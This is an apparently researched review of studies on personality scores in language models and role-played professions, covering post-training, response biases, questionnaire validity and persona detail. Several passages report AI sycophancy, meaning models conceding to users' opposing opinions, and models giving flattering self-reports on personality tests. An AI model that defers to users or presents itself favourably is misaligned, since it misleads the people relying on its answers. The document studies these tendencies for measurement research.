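In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave a Big Five questionnaire to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, without assigning them professions. Each model answered every item 27 times, under three general prompts and three randomness settings.

The researchers then used the scores to predict whether answers came from a base model or a tuned one. Higher openness (a coefficient of 1.48), higher agreeableness (0.74) and lower neuroticism (−1.20) all predicted a tuned model. Extraversion and conscientiousness made no significant difference. The confidence interval for agreeableness ran from 1.44 down to 0.03, just above zero, so tuning seems to have raised agreeableness less clearly than it raised openness or lowered neuroticism.

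Each of these coefficients is a change in log odds with the other traits held constant, not a difference between two averages. Han and colleagues read them as differences of about 1.5, 0.5 and −1 standard deviations, but the directions of the coefficients are more reliable than these sizes.

The scores predicted behaviour poorly. Han and colleagues compared the scores of 12 tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the models' risk-taking in a card game, social bias, sycophancy, and results on two measures of honesty. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. One large model, Qwen3 235B, did clearly better than chance.

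In the sycophancy test, the models answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Describing the model as an agreeable character greatly raised its agreeableness score but barely affected how often it gave in. A simulated nurse with a very high agreeableness score may therefore be no more likely than the default assistant to tell patients what they want to hear.

### Agreeable characters and agreement with users

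Shah and colleagues found a closer link when they compared many characters. They wrote 275 descriptions, many built around an occupation. These included a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing manufacturers and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse regain their independence. Thirteen small open-weight models rated how well 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy described each character, which gave an agreeableness score from 0 to 1.

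The models then played each character while responding to 4,950 opinions on topics from school grades to immigration, each ending with a request for agreement. Responses scored 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement or partial disagreement, and 0 for disagreement. The table gives the correlation between a character's agreeableness and its average agreement score. It also compares the more and less agreeable halves of the characters with the default assistant.

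| Model | Correlation | More agreeable half | Less agreeable half | Default assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
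| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Yi 6B | −0.29 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Nine models showed a significant positive correlation. Of the other four, Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything and three showed a significant negative correlation. The abstract reports a maximum Cohen's d of 2.33, for SmolLM3, but the paper's tables list 0.46 for that model and a maximum of 1.28, for OLMo 3.

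Models with a high correlation could still show little sycophancy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the more agreeable characters scored only 0.09, a quarter of the default assistant's score. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed less than the default assistant did, so the assistant's habit of agreeing evidently doesn't carry over to every role prompt. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character gives the model something to anchor its behaviour.

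The characters were not uniformly agreeable either. Their average agreeableness was between 0.40 and 0.59, near the middle of the scale, whereas GPT-4o mini's six occupational personas all scored at least 4 out of 5. However, Shah and colleagues wrote their characters to range from ruthless to saintly, and a job title alone doesn't tell a model how agreeable to be. The test also counts any agreement as sycophancy, even when the character might sincerely hold the opinion.

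### Which roles are close to the assistant

Lu and colleagues mapped where 275 roles lie inside three models. For each role, from analyst to ghost and whale, they collected answers to 240 questions under five prompts and kept the answers that expressed the role. They then averaged the model's internal activity while it produced those answers, which gave one vector per role.

These vectors varied most along a direction that was much the same in all three models. The evaluator, reviewer, consultant, engineer and tutor were at one end, near the default assistant, and the bohemian, bard, actor, hermit and ghost were at the other. To measure closeness to the default assistant directly, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector from the default assistant's vector and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

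Many white-collar professions are therefore already close to the assistant persona, so a model playing a tutor or an analyst can keep most of the assistant's manner. To play an artist, it has to change more. This might be why GPT-4o mini's artist was so much less conscientious than its other personas, although Lu and colleagues did not study that model.

A moderate push away from the assistant gave Qwen's economist a birthplace in São Paulo. When Lu and colleagues pushed further, the models often became theatrical. Gemma 2 27B's statistician praised "the sweet nectar of a bell curve's perfect symmetry". That is a caricature, but the researchers produced it by altering the model's internal activity, and an ordinary role prompt may never push a model that far.

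The axis also links this explanation to the one based on training text, because base models already contained an agreeable professional for post-training to build on. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the assistant end, the models completed "My job is to" with more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and "I would describe myself as" with more words such as "friendly" and "kind".

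### Fewer different answers

Post-training also appears to make a model's answers less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after post-training by having each version answer 200 questions ten times. The base model's ten answers to each question fell into an average of 9.26 groups with similar wording, compared with 3.58 for the tuned model. Giving the same answer every time may be an improvement on factual questions like these, but there is no single correct answer to how outgoing a nurse is.

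*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 pairs of base and tuned models on how well they predicted the distribution of people's answers. Tuning improved predictions when people mostly agreed and worsened them when people were divided. The improvement correlated at −0.94 with the entropy of the human answers and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8.

Many personality items are probably above that point. For example, if 10, 25, 30, 25 and 10 percent of nurses chose the five ratings for "I am the life of the party", the entropy would be 0.94. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to preference training, which rewards a model for concentrating on replies that score well. A base model has only learned to give some probability to everything people write.

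Their larger tuned models still predicted people better overall than the base versions, apparently because they followed instructions better. The tuned models also output percentages for a whole group, which is a different task from answering as one of its members.

As well as reducing variety, instruction tuning made models slightly worse at predicting individual people's responses (an average d of 0.11) when Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared tuned models with their base versions in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They used a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The tuned models' most likely answer was right less often, which greater certainty alone can't explain because it would not change which answer is most likely. The effect grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

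### Why this cannot widen the gaps

If post-training pulls every persona towards one assistant, its effect on the average scores is easy to work out. Suppose the model would otherwise have portrayed each profession accurately, and that post-training moves each persona a fraction w of the way to the assistant's score. With A as the assistant's score minus the human average over all professions,

m_j = (1 − w)·h_j + w·A

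The uniform shift a is therefore wA, and the slope b is 1 − w, which is always below 1. In the invented example of nurses and trial lawyers, the human average was 3.7. If the assistant scores 4.7 and w is 0.5, the professions are too agreeable by an average of 0.5 points, and the gap between nurses and lawyers falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

If post-training cut the difference between two group means from 0.6 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.15, Cohen's d would still double, from 1 to 2. Post-training could therefore explain some of the very large values of d in studies of role prompts.

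Training for helpfulness could not produce the gap in openness between GPT-4o mini's artist and accountant, which is at least twice the human gap after correcting for the standard deviation. A pull towards the assistant's personality makes the gap harder to explain, because it would narrow the differences between professions. If post-training had halved the gap, it would have been at least four times the human one beforehand.

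The narcissistic entrepreneur is also hard to explain by training for helpfulness, since the default assistant scores low on narcissism. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested models trained on different mixtures of text about AI, and found that post-training removed most of the differences in their dark traits. Telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy further. Hu and colleagues also found that even the best models predicted people's answers about Machiavellianism very badly, often worse than assuming that every answer is equally common. When an entrepreneur persona gives far more narcissistic answers than the default assistant, the difference must come from something other than training for helpfulness.

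Direct comparisons of base and tuned models are also evidence against a simple pull toward agreeableness. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one detail of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much this changed the log odds of choosing answer A over answer B. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

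Post-training shrank some differences and enlarged others. The average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the pair of base and post-trained models. At 4.96 times, an attribute that had raised the chance of an answer from 50 to 60 percent would raise it to 88 percent. In OLMo 3, training on example conversations strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the differences between genders shrank in all three tasks.

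Part of this growth may be general overconfidence. When Zhou and colleagues compared models with human surveys, the tuned version always responded more strongly to the persona, and it could match people less well than the untuned version. Making all its probabilities less extreme largely removed this disadvantage, but did not correct cases in which the model ranked the groups in the wrong order.

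### Making the role obvious

A defender of the post-training explanation can reply that assistants learn to follow instructions as well as to be kind. If a user asks the model to play an entrepreneur, a reply that sounds unmistakably entrepreneurial shows that the model has complied. Raters might prefer that reply to one that any sensible person could have written, even though a real entrepreneur would often write the less distinctive one.

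The best evidence for this habit comes from simulated customers. In one experiment from *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026), models played someone planning a trip with an assistant's help. They had the same private preferences as the human participants in an earlier study, including a wish for outdoor seating because of COVID. When the assistant opened by asking how they were, the human and the base model both said they were fine. The tuned model said it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

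Tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 assigned preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Kang and colleagues caution that the tuned models' count is inflated because they repeated the wording of their instructions, which made their preferences easier to detect than those the base models paraphrased. The tuned models were also explicitly told to simulate a user, whereas the base models continued the dialogue without that instruction.

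A persona that treats its job title the same way would bring up entrepreneurship whenever it could. This fits ChatGPT's answers as an entrepreneur, which scored the maximum for entrepreneurial identity in all 50 runs. A personality questionnaire gives the model dozens more chances to show that it is playing the role.

Other evidence is more indirect. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) argues that models learn to follow persona prompts during instruction tuning, as they learn to control tone and format. But the base models in the study by Zhou and colleagues already responded to personas, so tuning probably strengthens this ability rather than creating it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) altered the internal activity of two tuned models to bring out 53 traits. Exaggerated, emotional and attention-grabbing styles were among the easiest to bring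 out, while one of the models was already so respectful that pushing it further made no difference. When something moves these models away from their defaults, they may shift most easily toward exaggeration.

The habit of displaying an assigned role would explain why a persona exaggerates it, but not which traits the model associates with the role. An instruction to play an entrepreneur doesn't mention narcissism, so the model must have learned that association elsewhere, most likely from text. Post-training would then make it more visible.

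The preference stage of post-training, in which the model learns from preferred and rejected replies, may instead suppress some traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four traits through the training of OLMo 3. It found that their internal representations survived post-training, but the model expressed the traits less, and most of that drop came during the preference stage.

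Training on problems with checkable answers, which developers use to improve reasoning, can make models worse at playing a role. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) had models solve mathematics problems while playing a kindergartener, and a judge model compared how childlike they sounded. The models trained on checkable answers were steadier across personas but stayed in character less well. A reasoning model playing an accountant might therefore exaggerate less than an older assistant because the role influences its answers less.

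## How much of the effect comes from the questionnaire?

Most of the trait scores discussed so far come from models rating short statements on a numbered scale. Respondents' habits in using such scales raise or lower their scores regardless of personality, so part of the apparent exaggeration may come from how models fill in questionnaires.

### How answering habits distort a score

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to every answer on a twelve-item agreeableness scale. Eight items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement raises the score ("Respect others"), and four are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers it ("Get back at others"). The extra 0.5 adds half a point to each forward item and, once the scorer has flipped the answers, takes half a point off each reversed one. The trait score therefore changes by

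(8 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5) / 12 = 2 / 12 ≈ 0.17

With six items of each kind, the two effects cancel and the score doesn't change. With twelve forward items, the score rises by the full 0.5.

A balanced scale does not correct for social desirability bias. A model with this bias agrees more with "Respect others" and less with "Get back at others", and once the scorer reverses the second answer, both changes raise the score. Balancing also does not correct for extreme responding, a preference for the ends of the scale, which moves each answer further from the midpoint in the direction it already leans.

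The table shows how each habit changes the score of a respondent whose true agreeableness score is 4. The extreme responder gives answers that are 1.5 times as far from the midpoint of 3 as their true answers would be.

| Habit | Answer to a forward item | Answer to a reversed item | Score, eight forward and four reversed | Score, six of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
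| Acquiescence | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| Social desirability | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Extreme responding | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The last two rows match only because a score of 4 is already on the socially desirable side of the midpoint. For a disagreeable character with a true score of 2, social desirability raises the score to 2.5 and extreme responding lowers it to 1.5.

Some models avoid the extremes instead. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had models answer surveys as employees, based on descriptions that included role, sector and time in the organisation. In pilot runs, several models defaulted to the middle of the scale unless the prompt told them not to adjust for social desirability. Such answers would make simulated professions look too similar.

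The order and wording of the questions also matter, but less predictably. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open-weight models the same questions in 250 random orders, with output randomness turned off. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points. A Big Five score in their questionnaire averages about nine answers, so independent errors of that size would move it by only 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 points. But the errors may not have been independent, because the models could see the earlier part of the conversation and one odd answer could have influenced the next.

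Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the questions to suit language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers were about as unstable as before. They were generally less stable when the models reasoned before answering.

### Agreeing with opposites, and looking good

An early sign of trouble was that models agreed with statements that contradict each other. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured this by scoring forward and reversed items in the same direction, then subtracting the reversed items' average from the forward items' average. The result should be near 0, as it was on average among about a million people who had taken the test online. The model in the worked example would get 1. GPT-4 got 0.6, a higher score than 89 percent of the people, while GPT-3.5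 and Llama 2 got 1.5.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that GPT-4 gave more flattering answers when it saw more of a personality questionnaire at once, a bias that balancing cannot fix. They gave it a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, either one question per conversation or 20 at a time. Its agreeableness rose from 3.64 with one question to 4.41 with 20, and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average change was 1.2 human standard deviations, always in the flattering direction. GPT-4 could recognize the personality test from as few as five questions, and telling it that it was taking one shifted its answers similarly, even with a single question.

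The flattering shift persisted when every item was reversed, but at about half the size, 0.37 points compared with 0.76 when every item was forward-keyed. A tendency to agree with items can't explain this on its own, because it would have lowered the four desirable traits in the reversed version. Combining that tendency with social desirability doesn't quite account for the figures either. The original questionnaire mixes both kinds of item, so its shift should fall between the other two, but it was 0.81. The reversed version relied on negations, which may have changed the answers in some other way.

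Salecha and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier 2024 releases, without assigning them professions. Their result is still relevant to the idealised teachers in the study by Jiang and colleagues. The models in that study rated one statement at a time, which should have made the test harder to recognise, but the simulated teachers still scored as calmer and more honest than real ones.

### The case that the profiles are artefacts

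The broadest attack on model profiles comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. In their model of how a respondent answers, θ is the trait, b is a lean towards high or low numbers, and m is the midpoint of the scale. The average raw answers are then

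forward items: θ + b

reversed items: 2m − θ + b

A stronger trait raises one average and lowers the other, while the bias moves both in the same direction. People who agree that they worry about things tend to disagree that they keep their cool, so among people the two averages for neuroticism correlate at −0.82. Among models the correlation was +0.68, so a model that rated one kind of item highly tended to rate the other highly too.

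If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for a share of (1 + ρ) / 2 of the systematic variation. For neuroticism, that share is 9 percent among people and 84 percent among models. Across all five traits, it ranged from 9 to 16 percent among people and from 81 to 90 percent among models. Five models gave the same number to every item, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation.

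The bias also inflated internal consistency, which researchers usually measure with Cronbach's alpha. On scales with few or no reversed items, a model that tends to choose high numbers whatever the item says will look consistent. The models' alphas on these scales were between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally count as good evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items fell to nearly zero.

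More capable models were less biased, but not by enough to settle the question. Among open-weight models, size made little difference. The ten proprietary models had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

The figure of 81 to 90 percent describes differences between models with no role prompt. If assistants all have much the same default character, their traits vary little, and even a modest bias will account for most of the differences in their scores. Role prompts can add trait variation, as GPT-4o mini's artist and accountant show. The figure also leaves out social desirability, as Meyer and colleagues point out, because the calculation treats a model that consistently rates itself favorably as one with a desirable trait.

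Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, also found that default models differ little. Across the 244 models they tested, differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. The models may have been responding mostly to how good each statement sounds. Zierahn and colleagues also found that items written for people did not describe language models adequately, but adapted items could.

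They conclude that Big Five scores in models do not measure an equivalent of human personality. This may be less of a problem for role prompts, because someone who asks whether a simulated nurse answers like real nurses only needs their answers to be comparable. But that is also in doubt if four traits that are distinct in people rise and fall together in models.

### Questions that reveal what they measure

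Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, compared models' questionnaire answers with what the models are likely to write. They used 104 real queries, including requests to chatbots and letters to an advice column, each with five candidate replies. Earlier researchers had asked people how closely each reply resembled their own thinking, and labelled a reply with a trait if these ratings correlated with people's scores on that trait. Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each of eight open-weight models was to produce the replies labelled with each trait.

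Two Big Five questionnaires of different lengths ranked the traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77. The ranking based on the probabilities of the replies correlated at only 0.26 with the longer questionnaire and 0.11 with the shorter one. The trait an item belonged to explained 49 percent of the variance in its score on the longer questionnaire, compared with 9 percent expected by chance, but explained no more than chance in the replies.

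Song and colleagues suggest that the trait a questionnaire item measures is easy to recognise. An item about having "a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness, but the trait is less obvious in a dilemma over inviting a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip. When they asked seven of the models which trait each item measured, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 0.80 to 0.84 for the questionnaires but only 0.10 for the scenarios. A model can therefore answer a questionnaire consistently by recognising which items measure the same trait and expressing the same level of it in each answer.

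The alternative measure also has weaknesses. The probability of a reply depends on its topic, wording and length as well as on any trait it expresses, and the labels rest on fairly modest correlations among people. This noise could hide some real consistency. With only five traits to rank, the correlation for any one model is also very imprecise.

### The case that some scores are valid

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the main defence of personality tests for models, and it sets out a procedure for running them. It was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers had 18 models answer two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests under 1,250 prompts. Each prompt combined one of 50 short self-descriptions, with lines such as "I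 like to remodel homes", and one of 25 ways of putting the question.

The scores had to meet three requirements besides internal consistency. Convergent validity required that a character who scores high on extraversion in one questionnaire also score high on it in the other. Discriminant validity required that scores for the same trait match clearly more closely than scores for different traits, with an average difference of at least 0.40. Finally, the scores had to relate to other measures as they do in people. For example, agreeable characters should report less aggression.

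| Model | Correlation for the same trait in both questionnaires | Average lead over correlations between different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o passed, but GPT-4o mini, which produced most of Obschonka and Fisch's results, narrowly missed the standard for distinguishing between traits. Base models failed altogether, which will complicate using questionnaires to find out whether the caricature existed before post-training.

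These results conflict less with those of Meyer and colleagues than they seem to, because Meyer and colleagues compared many models, each answering as itself, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues compared many characters played by the same model. Research on role prompts resembles the second design, so the validity results are more relevant to it. When Serapio-García and colleagues described characters with trait adjectives at nine levels of intensity, the scores followed the instructions closely in 11 of 12 models.

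However, the 11 related tests were questionnaires too. A model that recognises agreeableness in one questionnaire will probably recognise aggression in another, so its answers can correlate as expected even if its behaviour doesn't match them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that the Big Five answers of models given personas were as internally consistent as people's, but correlated with the models' behaviour at only about 0.06 to 0.07. Serapio-García likewise warned in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and still act aggressively on a task.

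The most defensible position seems to be between the two camps. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models the same tests repeatedly and in several languages, and found that their profiles contained stable information about each model but also depended on the language. Answers like these can show how a model responds to a role prompt on a questionnaire, but they are weak evidence of how the persona will treat a patient or a client.

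### Choosing between equally flattering statements

One way to reduce social desirability bias is to make the respondent choose between two statements that sound equally good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built such a forced-choice test in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement would be in an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9. In a check on single adjectives, the two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

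An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements about different traits. One pair is "Am the life of the party" (6.47) and "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (6.45). The respondent says which statement is more accurate, and by how much, on a seven-point scale. Wanting to look good raises the appeal of both statements by almost the same amount, so it has little effect on the answer.

Okada and colleagues scored this test with a statistical model that estimates how strongly each statement appeals to the respondent and derives separate trait scores from those estimates. If they had simply counted the choices, every point for extraversion would have been a point lost for another trait, and all respondents would have had the same total.

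Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles. Each persona answered the same 60 statements as ordinary ratings and as forced choices, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The size of the bias was the average change between the two instructions divided by the standard deviation of that change across personas.

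With ordinary ratings, telling the models to impress significantly shifted their answers in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. The shifts were roughly as large as those reported for people told to fake a good result. With forced choices, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. A small bias could still go undetected with 50 personas, and some models still showed a noticeable one.

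The forced-choice test recovered the intended profiles reasonably well. Under honest instructions, the correlation between the personas' assigned and estimated traits was 0.50 or above for most models. Ordinary ratings often recovered the profiles better, but the comparison is slightly unfair because they collected 60 answers from each persona, while forced choice collected 30.

Okada and colleagues described their personas by traits rather than professions, and they matched the statements in each pair for how desirable they are in adults generally. Their raters found "Have a sharp tongue" and "Retreat from others", for example, about equally undesirable. But in a trial lawyer, a sharp tongue may be forgivable or even useful, while retreating from others is a handicap. A model playing a lawyer could therefore still choose the sharp tongue because it suits a good lawyer better, and the lawyer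 would score as less agreeable. Matching the pairs separately for each profession might prevent this, but it could also hide a real difference between lawyers and other people.

### What a shared bias cannot explain

When researchers compare two professions, a bias that adds the same amount to both cancels out. With β as the amount that bias adds to a profession's trait score,

measured gap = true gap + (β_nurse − β_lawyer)

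If social desirability raises every profession's score equally, it could help explain why simulated teachers look too good, but not why a simulated artist and accountant differ too much. If anything, a large shared bias would narrow the gap between them, because neither score can go above 5.

Differences in acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, are an implausible explanation for the largest gaps between roles. GPT-4o mini's artist scored 1.84 points higher on openness than its accountant. On a scale with eight forward and four reversed items, adding one point to every answer raises the score by only a third of a point. Acquiescence would therefore have to raise each of the artist's answers by about 5.5 points more than the accountant's, which is impossible on a five-point scale, where two answers can differ by at most four points.

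Extreme responding is harder to dismiss, because the same habit can affect two professions by different amounts. In the invented example of nurses and trial lawyers, moving every answer 50% further from the midpoint of 3 raises the nurses' average from 4.0 to 4.5 and the lawyers' from 3.4 to 3.6. This one habit therefore widens the gap between them from 0.6 to 0.9 and also raises their combined average.

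Extreme responding should widen every trait's gap by the same factor, unless scores hit the end of the scale. When GPT-4o mini played an artist and an accountant, it greatly exaggerated the real gaps between the two professions in openness and conscientiousness, but hardly exaggerated the gap in neuroticism. Extreme responding may have contributed, but it does not explain this pattern on its own.

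That leaves a bias that changes with the role. A model might claim more warmth as a nurse and more toughness as a lawyer because those qualities make each look good at the job. No published study appears to have measured response bias separately for a range of professions and compared the results with people who do those jobs. Tosato and colleagues came close by testing a teacher persona, which scored higher on desirable traits and lower on undesirable ones than the default assistant. Because they tested only one ordinary profession, they could not show whether a lawyer or accountant persona would have shifted less.

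The closest test concerns values and demographic groups. Song and colleagues had seven models answer as, for example, a man, a person over 80 or a right-wing voter, and compared the change in ten values with real group differences in the European Social Survey. On the longer of two questionnaires, the models moved in the right direction in 62 of 80 cases, but the average change was 0.67 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.20. On the shorter questionnaire, the average change was 0.71. When measured from the probabilities the models gave to replies to realistic queries, the change was 0.37, and its direction was right in 40 of 80 cases, the rate expected from guessing.

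The personas thus looked like exaggerated versions of real groups in the questionnaires but not in their replies. The threefold excess is less certain than it looks because it depends on the standard deviations used to put models and people on one scale. Each persona was also compared with the model's default answers, so part of the change may be common to every persona. If professions behave the same way, a questionnaire would overstate the differences between a simulated nurse and a simulated lawyer even when it gets their direction right.

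## Does a fuller description of the person make the portrayal realistic?

The prompt "You are a teacher" doesn't say whether the teacher is new to the job or close to retirement, or whether they enjoy a noisy classroom or dread parents' evenings. Such differences are much of the reason real teachers answer a questionnaire differently from one another. A model given only the job title must fill in the rest, and if it fills in the most typical teacher every time, a hundred runs will simulate the same teacher instead of a hundred different ones.

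This explanation mainly predicts reduced spread. The variation in a trait score among real teachers has two parts:

total variance = variance between teachers + variance within each teacher over time

Repeating one prompt may capture only how much a single teacher varies, which is small. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) cites a study in which people took a personality questionnaire twice, 13 days apart, and their two scores correlated at a median of 0.887. This means about 11 percent of the variance comes from differences between occasions. If one person retook the test many times, the standard deviation of their scores would be about √0.113, or 0.34, times the population's.

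GPT-5's personality scores varied between runs roughly as much as one person's scores vary from day to day, as measured by standard deviation. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports 20 runs of a Big Five questionnaire in which GPT-5 was not assigned a profession. The standard deviations were between 0.16 and 0.37, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 among people. Depending on the trait, GPT-5's standard deviation was 22% to 41% of the human one.

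A short prompt need not have this effect, because a model could answer as a different teacher in every run. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) points out that researchers implicitly assume something similar when they treat each simulated respondent as a random draw from the people who fit the description. But it cites work by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu in which GPT-3.5 gave the same or nearly the same answer every time to several nuanced social-science questions. Post-training, which tends to narrow a model's answers, may be part of the reason. The spread of answers therefore shrinks only when the prompt doesn't specify an individual and the model keeps choosing the typical one.

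In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The level assigned in the prompt accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in their scores, while differences between repeated conversations with the same set-up accounted for about 7 percent. If models treat professions the same way, simulated nurses will differ little unless their descriptions differ.

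Answers that vary between runs can also be unrealistic. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) used models in place of security professionals, and repeated runs of the same persona gave answers that overlapped only partly. Yet the models' answers had little in common with those of human experts, and in most comparisons the similarity was zero.

### Does a job title ask for a performance?

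A short prompt could also lead the model to exaggerate the differences between professions, if it treats the job title as a request to make the role obvious, much as the simulated customers did with their assigned preferences. With no other facts in the prompt, the model may treat the title as relevant to every question.

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly for professions. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tested it indirectly by simulating respondents to an international social survey with three prompts. One told the model to immerse itself fully in the persona, another asked it to predict the person's most probable choice, and the third only told it to answer as someone with the listed traits. Accuracy varied, but the study's two main patterns held for all three. In *Stable Personas*, too, prompt design explained less than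 1 percent of the variance.

These results are some evidence against the idea that the word "play" or "act" causes the exaggeration. But all the prompts described the person, so the model could have emphasised the description each time. A better test would mention the job in passing, among a dozen other facts, and check whether the gaps between professions shrink.

### Three ways to be realistic

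If the model exaggerates because it lacks information about the person, whether a fuller description helps depends on the kind of realism a researcher wants. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. The simulated answers can have the right average, they can also vary as much as people's do, and each simulated person can also answer like the real person it represents. If a hundred simulated nurses swapped answers at random, the average and the spread would stay the same, but the match with individual nurses would disappear.

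Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers and found that 35 checked only averages, 11 also checked the distribution of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. A method can therefore look successful in one paper and fail in another without the results contradicting each other.

### Who writes the extra detail

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for detail. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, they argue that a detailed and realistic profile is all a model needs to portray a person realistically. They had DeepSeek-V3 answer a 120-item Big Five questionnaire as 600 invented people, and compared the average scores at different ages with those of real people. The table gives the distance from the human curves, so lower numbers mean a closer match.

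| Personas | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written profiles based on census data | 28.7 | 37.9 | 21.1 | 34.5 | 32.2 | 70.3 |
| The same, told not to seem perfect | 30.8 | 30.5 | 24.4 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 63.5 |
| Model-written life stories of at least 2,000 words | 11.9 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 27.6 | 10.0 | 51.2 |
| Literary characters by human authors | 11.1 | 7.3 | 13.8 | 13.2 | 4.9 | 23.8 |

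The ordinary profiles produced people who were too agreeable, too conscientious and not neurotic enough. Asking the model to be honest helped a little, and the life stories helped more, although they made extraversion worse. The literary characters came by far the closest to the human curves.

That last result is odd evidence for realism, since the characters are fictional and nobody chose them to represent a population. Perhaps novelists give their characters faults, which offsets the model's tendency to invent pleasant people. The four sets also differ in more than their amount of detail, so they are a weak basis for a scaling law. Bai and colleagues compared averages by age, so a close match doesn't show that people of the same age varied realistically.

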